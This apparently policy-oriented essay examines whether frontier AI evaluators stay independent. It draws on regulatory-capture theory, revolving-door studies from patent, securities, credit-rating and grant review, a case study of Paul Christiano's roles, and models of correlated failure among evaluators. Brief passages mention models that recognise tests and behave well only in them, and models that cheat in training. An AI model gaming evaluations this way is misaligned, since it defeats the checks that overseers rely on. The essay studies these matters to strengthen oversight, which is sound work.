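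An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. Someone who spent years at a developer may judge its models impartially, while someone with no visible tie may be hoping for a job there. Readers of a report can't know the evaluator's motives, so they have to judge by appearance. They rely on it more than usual in frontier AI because developers keep much of the evidence confidential and outsiders can't check the findings.

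The accountants' test is less crude than it may sound because it specifies an "informed" observer. Rather than reject every former employee, such an observer would ask how long ago the person left, whether they still own shares, and whether they are judging their old team's work.

Independence from developers is also different from independence from politicians. The US centre doesn't depend on developers' money, but officials could still drop Burns and stop it publishing its results. A government that is fighting one developer and friendly with others might want harsh findings about that one and mild ones about the others. Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture as well as capture by industry. They want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, so that evaluators don't decide which risks call for regulation.

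Protecting evaluators from developers can make them dependent on politicians. A California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency designate evaluators that show expertise and independence. A federal draft from June would have the US centre license evaluators. A licence could help an evaluator resist pressure from developers, but whoever grants it may be able to take it away. The California law doesn't require developers to use the evaluators it designates, so those evaluators would still depend on developers' willingness to be tested.

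### The chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it

A definition from financial auditing combines competence and independence in one number. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. Applied to AI evaluation, it is

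q = d × r

where d is the chance that the evaluator finds a fault that is there, and r is the chance that they report it once they have found it. Competence mainly affects d and independence mainly affects r.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluators.

| Evaluator | Faults found (d) | Share of those reported (r) | Faults found and reported (q) |
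|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Outsider | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Insider with better safeguards | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The insider in the first row reports only 60 per cent of the faults they find but still delivers more than the outsider. This holds as long as the insider reports more than 47.5 per cent of them (38 divided by 80). An insider who reported only 40 per cent would deliver 32 per cent of all faults, less than the outsider's 38 per cent. Raising the insider's reporting rate from 60 to 90 per cent would add 24 percentage points, while making the outsider report everything would add only two. Safeguards on reporting therefore help most when they apply to people who find many faults.

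DeAngelo argued that having many clients helps keep r high, because an audit firm caught hiding one client's breach would damage its business with the others. This incentive is weaker for a firm that audits only a handful of AI developers.

The formula also leaves out how the evaluator chooses where to look, which matters a great deal for AI. A lack of independence can affect that choice, and so lower d as well as r. Suppose a quarter of all faults lie in areas that the insider never examines, perhaps because they trust the former colleagues who work there. If the insider finds 80 per cent of the rest and reports 90 per cent of those, the share of all faults reported falls from 72 to 54 per cent (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9). A rule about reporting can't recover the missing faults, because the insider doesn't know about them.

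A higher r can also lower d, because a developer that gives access voluntarily may give less of it to an evaluator who reports everything. An evaluator might be right to stay quiet about small faults to keep the access needed to find large ones, but an evaluator who had become too lenient toward the developer would give the same explanation.

The reporting rate doesn't account for severity, so an evaluator who reports nine trivial faults and hides one dangerous one still has a rate of 90 per cent. The formula also has no penalty for false alarms, so an evaluator who called every model dangerous would score perfectly. A report does little good if nobody believes it, which is one reason even an independent evaluator should also appear independent.

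Researchers can estimate d by planting known faults in a model and counting how many an evaluator finds. Estimating r is much harder, because a fault that an evaluator finds but doesn't report leaves little trace.

### How capture happens

Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees. Several theories try to explain how this happens, and they call for different remedies.

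In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people have come to identify the article with that idea.

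One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better.

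These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effect of good roads could also arise if states were trying to protect weaker roads. So the evidence shows that interests influenced the limits, but not that they fully determined them.

On Stigler's account, a captured overseer can be strict. Established AI developers could benefit from tough tests that smaller rivals can't afford. An evaluator who found and reported every fault with such tests would score perfectly on DeAngelo's formula but might still be serving the largest companies.

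A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article rejects his general rule. It argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a regulation will do good almost always matter, and that researchers should therefore study where those beliefs come from.

Kwak (2014), a law professor, offers one answer in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, based on American bank regulators before the crisis that began in 2007. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social network. When the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an employee of the institution's existing regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had taken the employee for a member of the visiting team.

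Most of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the platoons were assigned at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were also effectively random. These experiments show that group membership and status can affect behaviour without any material reason, but not how large the effect is on a regulator who spends months on a decision and has to justify it in writing.

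Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. The bank regulators, for example, had plausible arguments for deregulation. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded the problem again and added that useful data are hard to find. It is therefore reasonable to guard against cultural capture, but not to accuse anyone in particular on the basis of it.

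Group identity can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. Many AI evaluators probably joined because they worry about AI, which may make them harder to capture. But people on developers' own safety teams often share that worry, so evaluators may come to see the people they are checking as part of their own group.

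Companies can also capture their overseers through the information they provide or withhold. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that American administrative law encourages companies and others to send agencies too much information rather than too little, which makes decisions obscure to everyone except the best-informed insiders. An AI developer could likewise swamp a small evaluation team with logs, or withhold the one log that matters. Even a cooperative developer has this kind of influence, as OpenAI did when it supplied benchmark scores to METR.

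*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. Selling shares and recusal help mainly against the material interests Stigler described. They do little about cultural capture, and recusal can make control of information worse if the people recused were the only ones able to notice that something was missing.

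### Paul Christiano's career as a test case

Paul Christiano has worked on almost every side of AI oversight: at OpenAI, at the nonprofit that METR grew out of, on Anthropic's trust and in the US government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that the committee has final authority over the release of new models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed that year to putting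 safety and security decisions before financial considerations.

The OpenAI Foundation says that in his remaining work as a government adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. That appears to include evaluations of competitors' models, which makes sense because a harsh finding about Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. The recusal removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators for the work he knew best.

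Recusal can't change the work Christiano has already done. For some of his time in government, he tested models from a former employer that later put him on its board. There is no public evidence that this affected any finding, and he may not have expected the appointment. But a reasonable outsider can't rule out that it did, so his earlier work now looks less independent than it did before.

His former role at Anthropic's trust is harder to classify, because he was overseeing the company rather than working on its models. The biases from ties to two competitors might partly cancel out on the question of whose model is more dangerous, but they wouldn't on questions where the developers want the same thing, such as how much outside testing the law should require.

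Christiano also has a more personal tie, because at OpenAI he contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training in which people's preferences shape a model's behaviour. When he judges a model trained this way, he is partly judging an approach he helped to create. He probably understands its weaknesses better than almost anyone, but his reputation partly depends on it. Neither disclosure nor recusal would do much about this, because the approach is so widely used.

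The OpenAI Foundation also owns a significant stake in the company. Even if Christiano owned no shares, he would be helping to direct an organisation that becomes richer when OpenAI does. He could end that tie only by leaving the board. A board member who can stop a release may still do more good than an outsider who can only criticise it, but the committee is not an outside check because it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

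Christiano's appointment drew criticism, reported by Financial News, that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. His public position doesn't fit that account very well. According to Jordan News, he has warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces this risk to an acceptable level. A company that only wanted a supporter would probably have chosen someone else. But a company can also gain credibility from a critic who speaks freely and changes little, so it would be better evidence of independence if the committee delayed a release that OpenAI's management wanted.

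Christiano's defenders could also argue that long acquaintance makes a critic better informed and harder to mislead. With his inside knowledge, he knows which records to ask for and which reassurances to question, and that is a good defence against control of information.

This seems right for technical claims he can check himself, but less convincing where he has to take someone's word, because people who know each other well tend to trust each other more. He could probably spot a misleading training record, but he might accept a former colleague's assurance that a missing one was unimportant. He also left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so he will have to learn much of what has changed since then from the people he now oversees.

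## How changing sides affects judgement: evidence from other fields

Nobody can know how Paul Christiano would have judged the same models without his ties to developers, so his career alone can't show how much such ties matter. Economists have studied the question in other fields, where hundreds of people changed sides and left records of their decisions.

An official who hopes for a job in industry may be lenient with the firms that could offer one. If this is common, we would expect officials who later leave for industry to have been more lenient than their colleagues. We would also expect them to have been most lenient towards the firm that later hired them, and more lenient when firms were hiring.

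The hope of an outside job could also make an official work harder to build or show off skills that firms will pay for. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the human capital hypothesis. It predicts that officials who leave were tougher or more accurate than those who stayed, and that officials improve when outside jobs become easier to get.

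A third possibility is that people who came from industry are better at overseeing it because of what they learned there. They should then outperform their colleagues from the start, whatever the state of the job market. If they are instead mainly sympathetic to their old industry, they should be more lenient from the start.

More than one of these can be true of the same person, which is partly why the studies seem to disagree.

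### Favours to future employers

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file inventors' applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms those examiners later joined. The office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't choose easy cases from firms they like.

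Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how patent examiners treated a future employer with how the same examiners treated other firms, adjusting for some firms filing better applications than others. Examiners granted 63 per cent of applications on average, but their grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them. With fewer adjustments, the gap was 11.9 points.

Other inventors' patents later cited the patents granted to examiners' future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often than would otherwise be expected, which suggests that the applications were weaker. This counts against the innocent explanation that examiners go to work for firms whose applications impressed them. Examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. The favour to future employers averaged 7.4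 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.

One test used the location of examiners' universities, because people tend to take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. They had all chosen a university before they examined any applications, so the applications can't have caused the preference.

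None of this proves that any examiner made a deal. An examiner may just prefer not to annoy a possible future employer. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the arrangement can work without an explicit agreement, because both sides can see how firms have treated helpful officials in the past. Whistleblower protection and similar measures against bribery then do little, because there is no explicit agreement to expose.

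The study also cannot show what would happen if the patent office stopped its examiners from joining these firms. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations from other patents than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to conclude much from this, but one interpretation is that these examiners made better decisions except when a possible employer was involved.

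Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, sometimes join companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. They found no inflation in the analysts' ratings of other firms. Market measures of credit quality suggested that the ratings of future employers had become less informative, which is evidence against the explanation that the analysts rated these companies higher because they knew them unusually well. The effect was modest, roughly 10 per cent of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

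### Working harder to get hired

The hope of a job had a different effect on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 of its trial lawyers across 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 per cent had left for private law firms. The researchers counted a lawyer as aggressive if the SEC collected more in damages, if the case also led to criminal proceedings, or if the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

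In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more than other SEC lawyers. The two groups did not differ in how likely their cases were to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on this specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charging the chief executive. This would make sense if defence firms want to hire people who have shown they know how to win such cases.

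Greater ability may explain some of these lawyers' toughness, but deHaan and colleagues think it can't explain all of it, because lawyers who left for firms without an SEC practice weren't unusually tough. They also found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or were joining firms with many former SEC staff.

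The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC filed. The SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged, so the study could not detect a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, where dropping charges would be difficult, and found none. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a related objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research inconclusive on whether staff departures had weakened the SEC.

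*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) had better data on whether judgements were right, not just tough. It matched 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities built from bundles of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks sold these securities and often hired the analysts. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy by how much correction their ratings needed.

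Banks preferred accurate analysts. Kempf found that a Moody's analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, a relative increase of 78 per cent. The result held when she measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which Moody's could not influence.

To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate, Kempf used events that changed their chances of getting one. Banks' demand for staff sometimes shifted abruptly, and analysts' chances also seemed to improve when colleagues who had started in the same year, but rated other kinds of security, left for banks. Kempf estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. The estimate assumes that these events affected analysts' work only through their job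 prospects, and all the analysts came from one agency.

Kempf's findings agree with those of Cornaggia and colleagues where their questions overlap, although the two studies may seem to conflict because they address different questions. Being optimistic in general did not help an analyst get a job, but being optimistic about a particular bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire them. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2016) reported that analysts who moved to banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten.

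Evidence on bank regulators is broader but less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American regulators. The economist Cochrane (2014) noted in a commentary that about 10 per cent of the sample moved between regulation and industry in a year. Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, departures should instead be most common where enforcement is lax. They think the finding better fits "regulatory schooling", in which officials gain knowledge of the rules that banks will pay for, especially when enforcement is strict.

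But CVs don't record the decisions regulators made. A few regulators could do favours for particular banks without changing the pattern across a whole state, and a regulator who profits from knowing complicated rules has a reason to want them complicated. The CVs are more informative about retention. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

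Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators. They found that measures of the firms' risk fell after the hire, as one would expect if the firms wanted help managing risk. But a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might also hire a former regulator, and its later behaviour doesn't show how that regulator treated it while in office.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

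These studies mostly concern people leaving a job, but the case for staffing AI oversight with insiders depends on what people bring to a new one. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. That counts against the idea that industry experience makes people either better at the job or more lenient, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction, or two effects that cancelled out.

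Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured the two effects separately, using 93,558 grant applications that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered between 1992 and 2005. The NIH spends billions of dollars a year on medical research and relies on these committees of working scientists to choose the projects. The scientists who best understand an application often work on the same subject, and may want to see that subject funded.

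Li's method relies on a difference in what bias and knowledge do. A reviewer who is biased towards their own subject will favour every application in it, good or bad. A reviewer who merely knows the subject better will help the good applications and hurt the bad ones. In simplified form, the chance of funding is

P = a + bQ + cR + dRQ

where Q is the quality of the application and R is 1 if an influential reviewer works in the same area and 0 if not. The term c is the boost that an application gets regardless of its quality, so it measures bias. The term d is the extra weight that quality carries when a reviewer knows the area, so it measures expertise.

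Li then needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, and they often publish it even if the NIH turn them down. So Li searched for papers by each applicant on the same topic, published within a year of the committee's meeting, and counted how often other scientists cited them. Money from the grant would have arrived too late to affect most of those papers.

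The remaining problem was that good scientists get cited more, including by reviewers. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with merit. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and do most of the initial assessments, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. They differed in how much influence the reviewers close to them had, but they should have been about equally good, and Li found that they were on the available measures.

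Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by about half a percentage point for each additional permanent committee member who worked in the same area, when about 21 per cent of applications succeeded. Improving the application by about a quarter of a standard deviation would have raised the chance by the same amount. But the committees also judged these applications more accurately. When only one reviewer worked in the applicant's area, an extra 100 future citations were associated with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding if that reviewer was a temporary member, and a 1.09-point higher chance if the reviewer was permanent.

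To see which effect mattered more, Li calculated what the committees would have funded if they had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. Fewer of those applicants would have won, but the funded research as a whole would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations. The benefits of expertise therefore slightly outweighed the harm from bias, and the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that they "weakly dominate" it.

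Citations are a debatable measure of reviewers' judgement. If a whole field overrates a fashionable topic, its reviewers will fund it and their colleagues will cite it, so the reviewers will appear to have judged well. Li also warned, in an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a clubby field may put off newcomers, which a comparison of existing applicants would not show.

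The NIH's rules also kept reviewers away from applications by colleagues, co-authors and former advisers, so Li measured the bias that remained among people who shared an interest in a subject. Someone who had spent four years on an applicant's staff would probably not have been allowed to review that person's application.

Reviewers don't always favour work close to their own. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch describes a study in which reviewers were harsher on work near their own expertise. Li's framework allows for this, since a reviewer may see an applicant in the same area as a rival.

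A recent Italian study isolates expertise more cleanly, because a public lottery chose the evaluators. Would-be professors in Italy must first satisfy a national committee of five professors in their discipline. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, found that replacing an average member with one whose publication record was a standard deviation stronger lowered the pass rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 37 per cent. The stronger committees also ranked candidates better, since the candidates they passed went on to earn more citations and those they failed earned fewer. Members who sat with a more accomplished colleague also wrote longer and more complex reports. Some results suggest that the first strong member helped more than later ones, which would be good news for an overseer that can recruit only one or two insiders. However, the study measured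 the effect of a strong publication record, which is different from having worked at the organisation under review.

### Why the results differ

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) observes that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency they study. Some of that variation comes from what they compare. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared people who left with people who stayed, and found that those who left were at least as tough. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same person treated different firms, and found favouritism. Kempf made both comparisons and found both results. So an official can be better than their colleagues on average and still do worse on cases involving a future employer.

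The kind of skill a future employer wants also seems to matter. A firm that defends clients against the SEC needs people who can win difficult cases, and a prosecutor demonstrates that ability by winning them. A bank that trades complicated securities has good reason to want an analyst who can value them. A patent firm also wants technical skill, but it earns fees by getting patents granted, and an examiner can be generous to it without harming their own reputation.

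How easily others can see a bad decision probably matters too. The court record shows the SEC lawyer's name and the damages. At Moody's, a separate team revised bad ratings, and investors who relied on them lost money. Patent examiners face much less scrutiny, because supervisors mostly approve what junior examiners send them and a weak patent may never attract attention. But the law firm handling the application sees the examiner's name on every letter. This explanation was fitted to a handful of studies after the fact, and nobody has tested it by varying one feature while holding the others fixed.

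### What carries over to AI evaluators

The main difference in AI is the small number of employers. At Moody's, analysts' favours to future employers did limited damage because they concerned a small fraction of the securities each analyst rated. An AI evaluator who wants to join a particular developer may spend a third of the year on that developer's models.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that evaluators who hope to move to a developer report 10 per cent more faults than their colleagues in general, because they are keen to impress, but 20 per cent fewer at the company they want to join. If a share s of all faults are at that company, the overall change is

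0.10 × (1 − s) − 0.20 × s

At s = 0.05 they report 8.5 per cent more faults than their colleagues. At s = 1/3 they report the same number, and above that they report fewer. If they are also slightly more lenient towards every other developer that might hire them, as the patent examiners were with nearby firms, the gain disappears at a lower value of s.

Two other features of AI make favours more likely. Patent examiners were most generous when firms were hiring, and AI developers have been recruiting people from oversight. The financial reward for changing sides is also far larger in AI. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, and a newly qualified patent attorney up to about $160,000. METR already pays several times an examiner's salary, and developers add stock. A larger reward should strengthen the incentives both to show skill and to please, so we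 can't tell from its size which effect is stronger. None of these studies measured how evaluators judge a company when they already own shares in it.

AI seems closer to the SEC than to the patent office in the skill that employers reward, at least for technical staff. Developers need people who can find faults before the public does, and an evaluator who catches a model cheating has shown that ability. This is less true of officials whom a company hires for their contacts. Evaluators' work also appears less visible to outsiders than work in any of the other fields. The US centre has stopped publishing its results, developers redact some of what outside evaluators write, and no separate team revisits findings to correct them. A study of AI evaluators would also probably miss more than the SEC study did, because an evaluator can do a developer a favour simply by not pursuing a line of questioning.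 However, evaluators usually work in teams, so each has less discretion than a patent examiner, except where only one person can interpret the training records.

Li's study is the best guide available to hiring evaluators from developers, and it gives some support to doing so. These evaluators probably have a greater advantage in information than NIH reviewers do, since so much knowledge about frontier models is secret. But they also have closer ties than the NIH allows, and the consequences of mistakes are different. When an NIH committee backs the wrong project, it wastes a grant. An evaluator who overlooks a dangerous fault could do much more harm than one who errs equally far towards caution, so a narrow advantage for expertise in the average quality of decisions might not carry over to frontier AI. The evidence against letting evaluators expect a job with a developer is stronger than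 the evidence against hiring people who used to have one, although researchers have studied moves from industry into oversight much less than moves the other way.

None of the studies here includes AI evaluators, and a comparable study of them would be difficult. Tabakovic and Wollmann had about a million decisions, each with a named examiner and a later measure of quality. METR has only a few dozen staff, its reports are written by teams, and nobody has a list of the faults that evaluators missed. Even if every evaluator's career and findings were public, the sample would be so small that one or two unusual people could decide the result.

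## Why evaluators with the same background miss the same things

Evaluators who own no shares in a developer, don't want to work there, and report everything they find could still miss a dangerous fault. Two of them could miss the same one if both learned their trade at developers where nobody had come across a fault like it. This is correlated failure, the tendency of several checks to miss the same fault for the same reason.

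Correlated failure can look like capture from outside, because in both cases evaluators fail to report a fault. But captured evaluators make mistakes that suit the companies they oversee, whereas a shared blind spot may lead to mistakes that help nobody. The developer might want to know about the fault as much as anyone.

Former colleagues may have learned the same explanations of why models misbehave, and so look for the same signs. They may also use the same methods. If they all judge a model by setting it tasks, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will fool them all. Shared threat models, meaning assumptions about who might cause harm and how, can leave the whole group unprepared for an attack that none of them has imagined. Former colleagues may also share a sense of what is normal. People who have watched hundreds of models cheat in training may stop thinking that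 a little cheating is worth reporting.

### The chance that two evaluators both miss a fault

A second evaluator is only useful for the faults that the first one misses. If each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation, not the reporting rate in the earlier formula for finding and reporting faults. At r = 0 the two evaluators miss faults independently, and the chance is p². At r = 1 they always miss the same ones, the chance is simply p, and the second evaluator adds nothing. If their miss rates differ, the formula becomes

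P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

In an invented example, two insiders each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. If their misses were independent, 1 per cent of faults would get past both of them. With the correlation, 6.4 per cent do, because the second insider misses 64 per cent of the faults that the first misses. Suppose an outsider replaces the second insider. The outsider misses 30 per cent of faults, three times as many as the insider they replaced, but their misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first insider's. The share of faults that get past both evaluators still falls, to about 4.4 per cent.

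| First evaluator (miss rate) | Second evaluator (miss rate) | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider (10%) | None | – | 10% |
| Insider (10%) | Insider (10%) | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Insider (10%) | Outsider (30%) | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| Insider (10%) | Weaker outsider (60%) | 0.1 | 7.5% |
| Insider (10%) | Outsider after years among insiders (20%) | 0.3 | 5.6% |
| Outsider (30%) | Outsider (30%) | 0.1 | 11.1% |

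The outsider is the better second check if they miss less than about 49 per cent of faults. A second insider would be better if the correlation between the insiders were below about 0.37.

Competence should decide the first person chosen for a team, because two outsiders together miss more than one insider working alone, even when the outsiders' misses are only weakly correlated. Competence should also decide the second choice in work where outsiders would miss more than about half of what there is to find, which may well be true of reading training records. For most other work, a reasonably able person from a different background is probably a better addition than another insider.

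The fifth row concerns outsiders who learn the field by spending years with the people who practise it, as Harry Collins did with the physicists. They become more competent, but they may also pick up the insiders' assumptions. In this example the outsider's miss rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent while the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the pair misses more faults than before. The training would have been worthwhile only if the correlation had stayed below about 0.2.

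### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers hoped to get independent checks through N-version programming, which keeps programmers apart. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

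Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 per cent of cases.

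The test of independence used each program's own failure rate. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, and the programs fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

A similar calculation gives P₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in this experiment, that comes to about 126 cases in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed together. The difference between the expected and actual counts was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

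Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Working at separate institutions evidently didn't prevent the programmers from making the same mistakes, and the same could be true of evaluation bodies that have different names and funders but recruit similar people.

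The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents ran on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Outside evaluators who all rely on the same guide from a developer could similarly go wrong together.

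### Faults that are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain how Eckhardt and Lee had put this idea into a mathematical form in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

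E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which both people would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So two people can work in complete isolation and still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because one person's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

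The same reasoning shows how the insiders' misses could have a correlation of 0.6 without any contact between them. Suppose that one fault in ten is hard for people with their background, and that each insider misses 80 per cent of these hard faults and about 2.2 per cent of the others. Each then misses 10 per cent of all faults, and both miss the same 6.4 per cent, as in the earlier example. Nearly all the faults that both miss are hard ones.

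Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to people who use different methods and so find different things hard. The variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this assumption could be justified in practice. But a smaller covariance is still useful, even if it isn't negative. The outsider in the earlier example could miss about 48 per cent of the faults that insiders find hard and 28 per cent of the rest. They would be worse than an insider in general but better at finding the faults that an insider is most likely to miss.

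About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Another possible reason they gave is that compilers and early tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. AI evaluators may be in a similar position, because a developer's own staff normally test a model first. The faults left for an outside evaluator have already got past people with a developer's background, so a high proportion are probably ones that such people find hard to detect. An evaluator who thinks as they do would then perform worse than the evaluator's general record suggests.

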